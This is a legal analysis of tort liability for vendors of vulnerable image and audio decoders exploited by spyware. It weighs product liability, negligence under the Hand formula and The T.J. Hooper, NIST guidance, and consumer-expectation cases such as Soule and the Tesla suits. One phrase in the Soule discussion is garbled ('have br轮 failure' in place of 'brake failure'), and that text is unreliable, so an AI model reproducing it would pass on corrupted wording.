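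A plaintiff has the best chance when the decoder came preinstalled on a phone. They can sue the phone maker over a defective phone, as the plaintiffs did with the truck and the heart monitor, and avoid arguing about whether software is a product. They would need to win that argument only if they sued Dolby or Quramsoft. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on commercial transactions that the states have adopted, offers some help by analogy. Bexis notes that the Code counts a program as "goods" only when the program is embedded in goods. That definition comes from the Code's rules on secured loans, so it doesn't control a tort case.

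Updates complicate this because courts normally judge a product as it was when the maker sold it. If a later update introduced the flaw, or first exposed an old decoder to strangers' messages, the maker could say that the phone was not defective when sold. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the update is itself a product, or sue in negligence.

If the user instead downloads a photo app that contains the decoder, there is no physical object to sue over, so the plaintiff depends on rulings like *Garcia*. The result would vary by state and perhaps by judge. SCOCAblog describes two California courts that held Uber's app to be part of a transport service, and a federal court applying California law that held it to be a product. The plaintiff may do better by targeting only the parser. Bexis (2025) distinguishes courts that examine particular features from courts that classify the whole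 app, and a parser is easy to isolate. A messaging company may well provide a service, but the code that unpacks pictures on the customer's phone works the same way for everyone.

The hardest case is a hosted service, such as a website that converts photographs using a decoder on its own servers. An attacker might upload a malformed file, take over a server and copy other customers' pictures. Those customers never received the decoder, so it is difficult to say that anyone distributed it to them. Sharkey's test might still cover the site, because it runs the same code for everybody, but a court that follows section 19 closely would probably call it a service. The customers could then sue in negligence, as the California plaintiffs successfully did against Meta and YouTube.

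### Suppliers and phone makers

Product liability covers manufacturers, sellers and distributors. Stegmaier and Alexander (2026), who write from the defendants' side, add that plaintiffs have generally failed when they sued richer companies with no direct connection to the product. The shop that sold the phone can technically be held liable, though many states protect sellers who had nothing to do with the defect.

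The phone maker cannot avoid liability by blaming its supplier. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), the New York case that let injured people sue a manufacturer they had not bought from, involved a car wheel that collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court still held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. In strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that inspection would have revealed the defect. Samsung therefore answers for the Quramsoft and Dolby code in its phones, and Google for the Dolby code in its Pixels. Either could then try to recover the money from the supplier.

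The supplier can be liable as well. Under the component-supplier rule, which the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied in *Garcia*, there are two routes:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

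Garcia also sued Google, alleging that it contributed technology to the chatbot and supplied computing services tailored to Character Technologies' needs. The judge thought these allegations were enough for the case to continue against Google as a component maker. She said ordinary cooperation would not be enough, and contrasted it with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker. She also said Google would not count as a supplier if Character Technologies had only used similar technology that Google had made public. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025) nevertheless suggests that her reasoning could reach any company that provides a language model for others to build into their products.

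Dolby fits the first route because the faulty arithmetic was in its own code. It could argue that Google made a film decoder dangerous by using it on messages from strangers. That is a fair complaint against Google, but it probably would not clear Dolby of liability, because people also play video files from sources they have no reason to trust.

Quramsoft has a better version of this defence for Qmage, one of its formats. If Jurczyk is right that Samsung wanted Qmage for the artwork in its own apps, Quramsoft could argue that its decoder was good enough for trusted files and that Samsung exposed it to files from any sender. The plaintiff might then need the second route, and would have to find out how much Quramsoft helped build the decoder into Skia. The published accounts don't describe that work, so the plaintiff would need the companies' contracts and emails. The defence is much weaker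 for DNG, the format the LANDFALL attackers used, because people routinely receive photographs from others.

Google also supplies the operating system for phones it does not make. Its defense looks strong for the Qmage flaws on a Samsung phone, because Google publishes Skia but Samsung added the Qmage decoder to its own copy. An attacker could reach the Dolby flaw through Google Messages, however, so a Samsung owner attacked that way could argue that Google's app was itself a defective component.

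A company may be responsible for dangers that come from somebody else's part. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case, a manufacturer sold turbines without the asbestos parts that were added later. Sharkey explains that the US Supreme Court made the manufacturer responsible for warning about those parts, partly because the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn than the maker of the part. A phone maker is in a similar position, since it knows which apps can reach a decoder and the decoder's supplier may not.

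### Unpaid open-source authors

Much commercial software contains code that volunteers wrote and gave away. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) cites an audit of 1,067 commercial codebases, of which 96% contained open-source code and 74% had high-risk vulnerabilities. The 74% figure is for the codebases as a whole, so it doesn't show that volunteers wrote all the vulnerable code.

Most proposals for software liability would exempt these authors and hold the commercial vendor liable for whatever code it includes. Choi thinks that is impractical, because vendors cannot inspect everything they use. He compares donated code to donated food and blood. At common law, he argues, someone who gives away tainted food, even for charity, can be liable just as a seller can. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection. Choi wants a similar arrangement for code, with separate treatment for "code donors"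 and "code banks".

One of his examples is XZ Utils, a compression tool found in almost every installation of Linux. A single unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From 2021 someone using the name JiaT75 contributed useful work and gained Collin's trust, while other accounts pressed him to hand over control. He did so in January 2023, and a year later JiaT75 added a hidden way for attackers to get in. Another volunteer noticed before it had spread widely.

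The example shows how much can depend on one person, but it is a poor test of liability because JiaT75 deliberately deceived Collin and is unlikely to appear in court. Heartbleed would be a better test of Choi's argument, since the developers of a public software library simply left out a check.

Opponents say that open-source code is a public good and that the threat of lawsuits would drive volunteers away. Choi acknowledges that this view is widely shared, and a review of the legal scholarship found no article that supported including open-source developers in a liability regime. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy rejected the idea, and the European Union exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability would also face practical obstacles, because many contributors are anonymous and open-source licences usually disclaim it.

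Strict liability is also a poor fit for hobbyists. Section 402A applies to commercial sellers and section 19 to things distributed commercially, so a hobbyist who posts code online is probably outside both. The hobbyist can't raise prices to cover the cost of injuries either. That leaves negligence. Choi's food analogy is more persuasive there, but a court would still have to find that the hobbyist owed a duty to strangers who used the code inside someone else's product.

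These arguments are persuasive for volunteers, but much less so for a large company that publishes code as part of its business. They do not apply to Dolby or Quramsoft, which supplied their decoders commercially and kept the source code private.

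## Judging the vendor's conduct under negligence

An injured user can sue in negligence even where a court refuses to call the decoder a product. The user must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually name a precaution, such as testing the decoder with malformed files, and argue that a reasonable company would have taken it. Musser notes that whether the company owed a duty is ordinarily a question of law, separate from whether it took reasonable care.

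### The Hand formula

The best-known way of weighing a precaution comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges in New York harbour, and the row soon broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame because nobody was aboard.

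Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things:

- P, the probability that the barge would break away.
- L, the loss if she did.
- B, the burden of taking adequate precautions.

Under Judge Learned Hand's test in United States v. Carroll Towing, a barge owner is careless if B < P × L, meaning that a precaution would have cost less (B) than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L). Hand decided only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, in a harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

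When Hand's formula is applied to a decoder, P is the chance that an attacker exploits a flaw in it, and L is the harm to users. B is the cost of preventing this, including anything the vendor gives up, such as speed or an earlier release. P depends partly on where the vendor uses the decoder, just as Hand observed that a loose barge is more dangerous in a storm or a crowded harbour. A decoder that opens only the phone maker's own icons is fairly safe, but connecting it to a messaging app raises P even if its code stays the same.

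Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's cost with the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. *The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) gives the example of a railway whose trains have a 50% chance each year of starting a fire that destroys $200,000 of crops. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Devices that catch sparks would cost $35,000 a year and cut the chance of fire to 30%, which saves $40,000, so the railway is careless if it doesn't fit them. Electrifying the line would prevent every fire but cost $200,000 a year to save $100,000. By the same reasoning, a vendor might be careless for not fuzzing a decoder even if rewriting it in a safer language would have cost too much.

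Courts rarely do this calculation. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found 57 citations of *Carroll Towing* in the federal appeals courts and 49 in the state courts up to July 2002. Twenty-five of the 57 came from one court, where judges Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook favoured economic reasoning. Wright also found that Hand mentioned this kind of test in only eleven opinions and never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, finds more cost-benefit reasoning in the law, because appeals courts typically explain negligence in those terms. But he agrees that jurors seldom hear about it. Judges typically tell them to apply the standard of a "reasonable person" and leave them to work out what that means.

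A vendor that openly relies on the formula may even hurt its own case. Wright argues that most people think it unjust to expose others to a substantial, foreseeable risk for one's own profit, even if the profit exceeds the expected harm. He notes that courts often award punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, against companies that seem to have done this. If a vendor calculated in an internal memo that fuzzing would cost more than the likely injuries, the memo might therefore be the plaintiff's strongest evidence.

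The formula also needs numbers that nobody has. According to Pandya, Hand himself warned in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the factors are hard to estimate. They are probably even harder to estimate for a parser, because spyware, unlike a crop fire, is designed to go unnoticed, and attackers pick whichever target is weakest.

A decoder on millions of phones creates a tiny risk for each owner, and the total may justify expensive testing even if no single owner's risk would. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* questions why negligence law should compare total burdens with total losses when there are other ways to compare people's interests. The choice may not matter much for spyware. A few people suffer severely, while the cost of testing, spread over every phone sold, is small for each buyer, so testing looks reasonable whether interests are added up or compared person by person.

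### Industry custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A vendor accused of negligence will often answer that it followed industry practice. Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, explained why that is good evidence of care but not a complete defence. In March 1928 two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter, partly because their masters had heard one. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their radios were not working. The radios belonged to the masters, and the tugs' owner had neither supplied nor checked them.

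Only one towing company supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner could say that it had followed the usual practice. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is in most cases common prudence, but he held that an industry can't set its own standard, because it "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held the owner liable because a working radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and an obvious protection for barges that could not easily turn back.

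Lawyers usually cite *The T.J. Hooper* for the broad principle that a whole industry can be careless, but Judge Learned Hand didn't need that principle to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and some didn't, so there was no settled custom to overrule, and Hand said the court could at least conclude that the companies with radios were right. Someone suing over a decoder can therefore look for one competitor that took the precaution, without having to show that the whole software industry was careless.

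It also matters when the competitor took the precaution. Hand was impressed that the other masters had decided in the same weather, before anyone knew that barges would sink. What rival companies were doing when the decoder shipped is better evidence than an expert's opinion after the attack. Hand used some hindsight himself, however, when he wrote in 1932 that a suitable radio "can now be got at small cost", without giving its price in 1928. A software vendor should insist on evidence of what the precaution cost when the software shipped, because the cost of finding bugs has changed much faster than the cost of radios did.

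### What could prove the standard for a parser

Software has no accepted equivalent of the building code. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, write that no single standard covers the industry's very different products. But they give fixed passwords written into the code as one example of a choice that programmers generally agree no reasonable engineer would make. Shipping a parser for files from strangers without fuzzing it may be becoming another such choice, but the plaintiff would need documents and witnesses to show that it has.

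The most useful document is probably the Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices from NIST, the US standards agency. In the latest draft, Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, recommend several things that bear directly on decoders:

- Check all inputs, and use fuzzing tools to find problems in how a program handles them.
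- Add tests for vulnerabilities that people have already reported, so that the same errors do not return.
- Review another company's component in the context of its expected use, and review it again before using it in a substantially different way.
- Test the functions that depend on other companies' components. The authors include binaries in the code that companies should consider testing, so a phone maker can't assume that the advice stops where the source code does.
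- Consider new programming languages, or new features in existing ones, that rule out whole classes of vulnerability.

For fuzzing, the draft also cites an existing industry recommendation titled "Fuzz Parsers". This helps a plaintiff because it shows that the idea did not originate with regulators.

The framework is limited as evidence because private companies can choose whether to use it and it does not prescribe how to carry out each practice. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page adds that the framework is not meant as a checklist, that none of its examples is required, and that companies should consider cost and feasibility. A vendor that skipped fuzzing could say that it used other methods, but it would then have to show what they were. The framework also recommends keeping records of design decisions and of any exceptions to security requirements. The plaintiff can demand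 those records if they exist, and a vendor without them will struggle to show that it considered the risk.

NIST planned to finish version 1.2 of its Secure Software Development Framework by 31 March 2026, but its web page, updated on 13 April, still listed version 1.1 as the final text. The recommendation about safer languages is part of a practice that is new in the version 1.2 draft, so a plaintiff should not present it as long-settled advice.

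For a few years, two White House memos also required federal agencies to collect a signed form in which software suppliers vouched for their secure development methods. On 23 January 2026 the White House budget director withdrew both memos. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the processes "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to decide what to ask for. According to *Software De-Simplified* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the administration had already dropped a plan to add the form to federal purchasing rules.

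Defence lawyers will probably quote the word "unproven", but the complaint was about paperwork, and Vought still listed the framework and the form as resources that agencies may use. Because of the withdrawal, plaintiffs will less often have a signed statement from the vendor about how it built its software.

Separate guidance covers memory errors, the type of flaw in both phone decoders. In October 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a list of bad practices, which they revised in January 2025. They called it dangerous to build new products for critical infrastructure in languages such as C and C++ when a memory-safe alternative is readily available. For existing products, they asked manufacturers to publish a plan by 1 January 2026 for removing memory errors, starting with the most exposed code. In June 2025 CISA and the National Security Agency again recommended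 memory-safe languages, but accepted that companies would have to adopt them gradually.

None of this guidance bound phone makers, and CISA's bad-practices list was mainly for suppliers of critical infrastructure. In court, the guidance is useful as evidence of what a vendor could have known, even if the policy later changed. It can't show what a vendor should have known before it was published. For example, Quramsoft's Qmage decoder was on Samsung phones from 2014, ten years before CISA's list.

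All these standards are hard to apply because there is little good evidence about which security practices prevent harm. Just Security's *Bugs in the Software Liability Debate* compares software unfavourably with medicine, where randomised trials and systematic reviews are common, and warns that companies will fill the gap with paid experts. The lack of trials matters less where the plaintiff can show that a particular precaution would have found a particular flaw. A jury does not need a study of fuzzing if a fuzzer run on the shipped version produces the crash within days.

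The same article criticises a standard that would require only that vendors ship software without known vulnerabilities. Researchers tend to find flaws in popular components because those are the ones they examine. A company could therefore meet the standard by choosing an obscure component that nobody has tested, such as the Qmage format. Negligence law is more demanding because it sometimes requires a company to look for flaws it doesn't yet know about.

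### How AI changes the cost of finding bugs

AI tools have made that search cheaper. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. Together the systems found 54 of these flaws and correctly repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Outside the contest, researchers used a language model to help find the parsing bugs in Open5GS, the phone-network software.

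The $152 covers only the search for vulnerabilities. To make a decoder safe, someone still has to confirm each finding, write and test a repair, and get it onto phones. But the search used to take weeks of a specialist's time, and a vendor that could have run it for a few hundred dollars will find it hard to argue that B, the burden of taking precautions, was too high.

The contest systems worked from source code, so their results are most relevant to companies such as Dolby and Quramsoft, which have the source for their own decoders. A phone maker with only a binary has to do more work, as Jurczyk did with Qmage. Decompilers built on language models can help. Their mistakes matter less here than they would in court, because a tester can run the real binary on a suspect file and see whether it fails. A phone maker can also reduce the work by asking the supplier for the source code or test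 results before signing the contract.

Attackers can use the same tools, so AI probably raises the probability of harm (P) as it lowers the burden of precautions (B). Both changes make it easier for a plaintiff to prove negligence. The tools also affect what the vendor should have foreseen. If an inexpensive tool would have pointed to the missing check, the vendor can hardly call the flaw unforeseeable. If the vendor ran the tool and ignored its report, the plaintiff can prove actual knowledge. A large number of reports might help the vendor, though, if most were false alarms and it had a sensible method of deciding which to investigate first.

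A court should judge the Qmage decoder by the fuzzing tools available when Samsung shipped it, from 2014 onward, not by the AI systems of 2026. But Samsung and Google update their phones for years after selling them, so a plaintiff could argue that each update was a new chance to test an old decoder with whatever tools had become affordable.

### Choi's proposal to treat developers as professionals

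The legal scholar Bryan Choi has proposed that courts judge software developers by the standard they use for professional malpractice. That standard differs from ordinary negligence mainly in the role of custom. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court applying ordinary negligence can find that a whole industry fell short, whereas in malpractice the profession largely sets its own standard. Bambauer and Teplinsky describe the usual rule for doctors, who must provide the care that reasonably prudent, similar providers recognise as acceptable. Doctors don't have to provide the best possible care, and a patient's death doesn't by itself show that they failed to meet that standard.

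Choi's case rests on similarities between software and medicine. Society depends on both, and both go wrong fairly often even when competent people do the work. An outsider who sees only the bad result can't easily tell whether the cause was bad luck or poor work, so the court asks what competent practitioners would have done. Choi thinks this would be fairer to developers than expecting perfect code, while still holding the worst of them liable.

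In 1979, a federal court in New Jersey rejected an early version of the idea. *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (Scott, 2008) describes the case, *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register*, in which a business customer asked the court to recognise a new tort of "computer malpractice". The dispute was between two companies over a commercial contract, so the case is a rather weak precedent against a claim by an injured phone owner.

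A more serious objection is that software has no settled professional custom for a court to apply. Doctors have formal training, licensing boards and published guidelines for many conditions. Programmers' methods vary widely, and as Bambauer and Teplinsky point out, even identifying the relevant industry can be difficult. Any custom that does exist may be a bad one. If competent programmers normally write parsers in the ad hoc way that the LangSec researchers criticise, a malpractice standard could protect the practice that causes the vulnerabilities. Ordinary negligence would at least let the jury find that the profession's custom was itself unreasonable.

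Choi's supporters could reply that even if there is no agreed way to write software, there may be customs for narrower tasks, such as testing an image decoder that opens files from strangers. Jurczyk seemed to have such a standard in mind when he wrote that no decently tested parser would crash on the file he had altered. An expert witness could say much the same about Qmage under either rule. The two rules would differ more for Dolby, whose flaw might well have escaped a competent tester.

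Musser, who also favours malpractice liability, thinks the argument over reasonable care has distracted people from deciding who may sue. One can accept Choi's standard of care without accepting Musser's narrow limit on who may sue.

### Samsung and Quramsoft

The evidence of carelessness is strongest for the image code on Samsung phones. After the reports of 2015 and 2020, a reasonable company would have asked whether Quramsoft's other decoders had similar problems. A public talk by He and Wu in 2022 was another reason to check the DNG code.

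Someone attacked in July 2024 can't show that Samsung knew of the particular flaw, but they probably don't need to. The owner in *Carroll Towing* did not know that the ropes would fail that afternoon, only that barges in a busy harbour sometimes come loose. Samsung similarly knew that this family of decoders had contained dangerous errors and that strangers could send files to it. According to Project Zero, manual review or fuzzing could have found the DNG flaw, and a company of Samsung's size could afford either.

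Samsung's conduct between 2020 and 2024 is not public. It may have fuzzed the DNG code and missed the flaw, which would greatly weaken the claim. Project Zero thinks normal use or testing should have exposed one of the mistakes, which suggests otherwise, but only Samsung's records could settle the question.

Quramsoft had the source code, so testing would have cost Quramsoft less than it cost Samsung. Unless evidence emerges showing when Quramsoft heard about the flaws, the claim against it would rest on how it wrote and tested the code rather than on how it responded to reports.

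In a separate claim over slow patching, a plaintiff could point out that Samsung took about twice as long to fix the DNG flaw as it took to fix the far larger set of Qmage crashes. Releasing a patch too quickly can also be careless. Musser cites the security company CrowdStrike, whose apparently rushed and untested update in 2024 disabled computers around the world and contributed to losses of about $10 billion. Samsung could say that it needed time to test the DNG repair on many models, but it would have to explain why the Qmage repair took less time.

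### Dolby and Google

Dolby has a better defence of how it wrote its decoder, because Project Zero doubts that fuzzing would have found the flaw. It is not obviously unreasonable for a vendor to skip weeks of expert review for every component, at least before AI made such review cheaper.

The plaintiff's best answer is the compiler option that added a bounds check to Apple's version. As with the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, one company had the protection and others did not. NIST also recommends deciding which of a compiler's security features to use. Much would depend on whether Dolby knew about the option, and on how much it slowed the decoder or drained the battery. If those effects were small, Dolby would need a good reason for supplying other customers without the bounds check.

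Anyone attacked late in the long wait for the Pixel patch could base a claim on the companies' response, without arguing about the original code.

Google's conduct before the report looks worse than Dolby's in one respect. Google connected a film decoder to messages from strangers, the sort of changed use for which NIST recommends a fresh review, yet its own fuzzing apparently left the decoder out. Google seems to have had the skill and money to include it.

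Google would also find it difficult to argue that the sandbox filter missing from the Pixel 9 was impractical, because Google had written one into standard Android. Memory tagging is a closer question. Leaving it off by default was rather like carrying a radio that did not work, but a repaired radio had no real drawback, whereas checking every use of memory may slow a phone down. Google could argue that most owners would not accept a slower phone for protection against an attack they are unlikely ever to face.

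## What users may reasonably expect of a parser

Someone attacked through a decoder may be able to win a lawsuit without showing what a careful vendor would have done. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would reasonably expect. The jury doesn't weigh the cost of fuzzing or of a safer programming language.

### Comment i, *Barker* and *Soule*

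Under comment i to section 402A of the Restatement, a product is "unreasonably dangerous" if it is more dangerous than its ordinary buyer would expect, given "the ordinary knowledge common to the community as to its characteristics". The test therefore doesn't depend on what an unusually naive buyer or a pessimistic expert would expect. According to Clune (2024), this was the original test for all defects, and the right standard for design defects is now one of the most controversial issues in product liability.

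In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the Supreme Court of California made consumer expectations one of two ways to prove a design defect. The case involved a high-lift loader that toppled on sloping ground and injured its operator. The court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The second test usually requires a comparison with safer designs.

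The court reasoned that a maker who puts a product on sale implicitly promises that it will do its job safely. An injured person can therefore often use circumstantial evidence to prove that the maker broke this promise, even if nobody can identify the specific fault. This helps the injured person when the fault is in a closed binary.

The main limit on the test comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Soule v. General Motors Corp* (1994). Terri Soule broke both ankles when another car hit her Camaro. She said a badly designed or badly welded part had let a front wheel break loose and crush the floor into her feet. Experts for the two sides disagreed about the weld, the frame and the force of the crash. The court held that the trial judge should not have let the jury rely on consumer expectations, because ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in such a collision.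 It still upheld her $1.65 million award because the mistake probably hadn't affected the verdict.

*Soule* limits the consumer expectations test to cases in which users' "everyday experience" is enough to show that a design violated minimum safety assumptions. The court's examples were cars that explode while idling at stoplights, have br轮 failure as they leave the dealership, or catch fire in two-mile-per-hour collisions. The maker in such a case can't defend itself with expert evidence that the design was a sensible compromise.

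General Motors wanted the court to exclude all complex products from the consumer expectations test, and the court refused. Experts may still explain how a product failed and whether the failure caused the injury, but they normally may not tell jurors what ordinary people expect. An expert could therefore testify that a malformed picture caused the parser to overrun a buffer, and the jurors would decide for themselves whether phone owners expect a parser to handle such a picture safely.

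Other states' rules vary. *Soule* listed Hawaii, Arizona and Ohio among the states that accepted either test, and Michigan and Texas among those that had rejected the consumer-expectation test. That list dates from 1994, so a claimant would need to check the current rule. Florida looks favourable to claimants because its highest court held in 2015 that a plaintiff does not have to prove a reasonable alternative design. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida followed that decision in *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a case about driver-assistance software.

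### The phone owner's argument

The phone's owner should describe the attack as they experienced it. The phone was on, a picture or voice message arrived, and a stranger could then read the owner's messages or listen through the microphone. People receive pictures all day and assume this is safe. They can expect it to be safe without knowing what a decoder is, just as drivers can expect a car not to explode at a stoplight without knowing how its fuel system works.

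The zero-click attack on Samsung's Qmage decoder fits this argument best, because it required no action from the owner of a phone that could receive messages. The Dolby flaw is similar on phones where Google Messages transcribes incoming audio automatically.

Some older California cases support the owner. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger fell from her seat when a bus turned sharply. Her testimony and photographs showing that she had no bar to hold were enough to take the claim to a jury without an expert. In *Akers v. Kelly Co.* (1985), a metal plate bridging a loading dock flew apart hours after a forklift struck it. The appeals court thought that even a juror who knew nothing about such plates could conclude that no user would expect one to fly apart.

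*Akers* came before *Soule*, so a court may not follow it as far as the owner would like. But courts have since applied the consumer expectations test to asbestos products that gave off toxic fibres in normal use, a danger that users could not see. A hidden mechanism therefore does not by itself defeat the claim.

### The vendor's argument

The vendor can answer that everybody knows software has bugs. Phone owners regularly get prompts to install security updates, and Scott quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing that the average large application ships with hundreds or thousands of vulnerabilities. Musser cites research in which the median vulnerability went undiscovered for several years, and concludes that the mere existence of a vulnerability is weak evidence of the developer's fault.

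This is a weak answer in California. In *Barker*, the court refused to let the public's low opinion of a dangerous product reduce its maker's responsibility. The same court had already held that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective, even though the hole was obvious. The vendor would do better in a state where comment i is the only test, because the community's knowledge of a danger can defeat the claim there.

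Users may reasonably expect a decoder to work safely even though, as the vendor can also point out, they surely have no expectations about how it is built. *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a report from DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, describes a common view that consumers are ill-equipped to judge software security at all. But drivers know equally little about brake hydraulics, and they may still expect the brakes to work. Peck argues in the *Hastings Law Journal* that products that have hidden capabilities or are open to hacking need liability standards that track reasonable consumer expectations. Support for an obscure picture format that the owner never asked for would be a good example of a hidden capability.

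The vendor's best argument is that a decoder compromises a phone only if somebody builds a file to exploit it, whereas a car that explodes at a stoplight needs no attacker. DFRLab asks whether it is fair to hold software makers equally responsible for attacks by well-resourced states and by ordinary criminals. An ordinary owner can hardly say how long a phone should withstand attacks by professional spyware developers.

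In *Soule*, the Camaro's wheel failed only after an impact, and the court said consumers can't expect a car to stay intact in every accident. The vendor could use this reasoning by comparing Jurczyk's Qmage attack to a serious crash, because the attack was slow and had to get past the phone's defences. The owner can't easily keep those details from the jury, since under *Soule* jurors should know the full circumstances before they decide.

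The owner's best reply is the court's own example of a car that catches fire in a collision at two miles per hour. Something hits that car too, but so gently that any driver would expect it to survive. The dispute is therefore over whether a malicious picture is more like a bump or a serious collision. It seems like barely a bump to the person receiving it, but like a serious collision to an engineer who has read the attack code. The crude file that Jurczyk tried first only made an app crash. The harm came from taking over the phone, which was much harder.

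General Motors objected more broadly in *Soule* that jurors who see one accident and one injured person may forget all the other situations a design has to serve. A jury in a decoder case would likewise see one malicious file and none of the billions that opened safely. The court thought that limiting the test to everyday experience dealt with this problem. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, still criticize the test after decades of its use in court.

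### Two Tesla cases

The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows how narrowly a court may read *Soule*. Four days after buying a Tesla Model X, Mallory Harcourt left its door open and the key fob inside. Her two-year-old son climbed in, pressed the brake, shifted into drive and pressed the accelerator, and the car pinned her against a wall. She relied only on the consumer-expectation test. The trial judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, and the appeals court upheld that decision.

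The court said the test clearly applies to a familiar safety device in a familiar setting, such as the bar on a bus, and to an extreme malfunction, such as the exploding car. It acknowledged that lower courts had gone somewhat further, for instance with airbags, which one court called common enough for people to have expectations about. But another court refused to apply the test to an airbag in a low-speed crash. Courts have also rejected the test for rare drug side effects and for tyre treads that separated.

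Harcourt's case fitted neither situation, because a toddler starting a car is unusual misuse and the Model X had unfamiliar safety features, such as an optional PIN for driving. The court accepted that Americans may well expect two-year-olds to be unable to drive off in a car, but held that this was not enough. Almost every injury is unexpected, so a test based on surprise alone would make almost every product that hurt someone defective.

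That reasoning is a problem for a phone owner who says only "I didn't expect this." But phones are meant to receive pictures, so the vendor can't call receiving one misuse. The owner could argue that a takeover is an extreme malfunction, and should name a feature that jurors can understand without reading code, such as the phone's automatic processing of strangers' pictures before anyone opens them. The trial judge had faulted Harcourt for not identifying any such feature. A phone owner should also plead a risk-benefit argument, because Harcourt had given hers up and had nothing left when her argument about users' expectations failed.

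*Benavides* went better for the plaintiffs. A driver distracted by his phone crashed while using Tesla's Autopilot on a road that Autopilot wasn't designed for. The judge held that the plaintiffs could show a defect if a reasonable consumer in the driver's position would have expected the car to warn him or brake in time. Tesla objected that it hadn't designed the system to do either in that situation. The judge replied that this was why the plaintiffs' expert considered the system dangerous. By the same reasoning, Quramsoft couldn't defend Qmage just by saying it had designed the decoder only for trusted files.

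In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% at fault for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, the judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla planned to appeal.

The comparison between Autopilot and a decoder has limits. Neither Tesla case involved a hacker. The driver also knew about Autopilot and chose to use it, while hardly any phone owner has heard of Qmage. Florida requires expert evidence of a design defect, so the owner would still have to pay someone to analyse the binary.

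### Products that criminals misuse

Courts are more cautious about imposing liability when someone uses a product maliciously. Musser lists failed product liability claims over bullets used in a mass shooting, fertiliser that terrorists made into a bomb, and Tylenol capsules that someone had poisoned. The Tylenol case is the closest to hacking. Although consumers don't expect a painkiller to contain poison, the judge refused to make manufacturers bear the cost of "determined, criminal tampering by third parties".

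A phone owner can distinguish all three cases. The bullets did what their maker intended, the terrorists had altered the fertiliser, and the poisoner had altered the capsules. The sender of a malicious picture doesn't alter the phone beforehand; the phone, as its maker sold it, receives the file and fails to reject it. Still, these cases show that a judge may be reluctant to find a defect even when the injury is shocking.

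### When the buyer is a company

*Soule* suggests that if a product has only specialised users, their expectations may count instead of the general public's, and experts may testify about what those users actually expect. This would probably weaken a claim by a bank with its own security staff, because the bank's patching schedule and its reports from hired hackers would show that it expected its software to have flaws.

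*Rosburg v. Minnesota Mining* (1986), an earlier case about breast implants, shows the danger of relying on a patient's own expectations. The patient testified that she had expected her implants to last a lifetime without leaking. She lost after her own surgeon and another expert said that failures were to be expected.

Security staff know that parsers contain bugs, but they may still share some minimum expectations. For example, they may assume that a parser checks a stated length against the actual size of the message, which OpenSSL failed to do in Heartbleed. A dispute over these expectations would be much like one over industry custom in negligence, with expert witnesses on both sides.

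Vendors may also cite the "sophisticated user" doctrine, under which a maker isn't liable for failing to warn people of a risk they should have known about from their expertise. The Supreme Court of California considered it in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a case about an air-conditioning technician. But the doctrine is about warnings, and knowing that decoders are risky doesn't let a bank repair one it has only as a binary.

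An employee with a company phone may reasonably expect more of its parser than the company may. The employee uses the phone as anyone else would, and it would be odd to say they are entitled to expect less because a colleague in the security department knows more.

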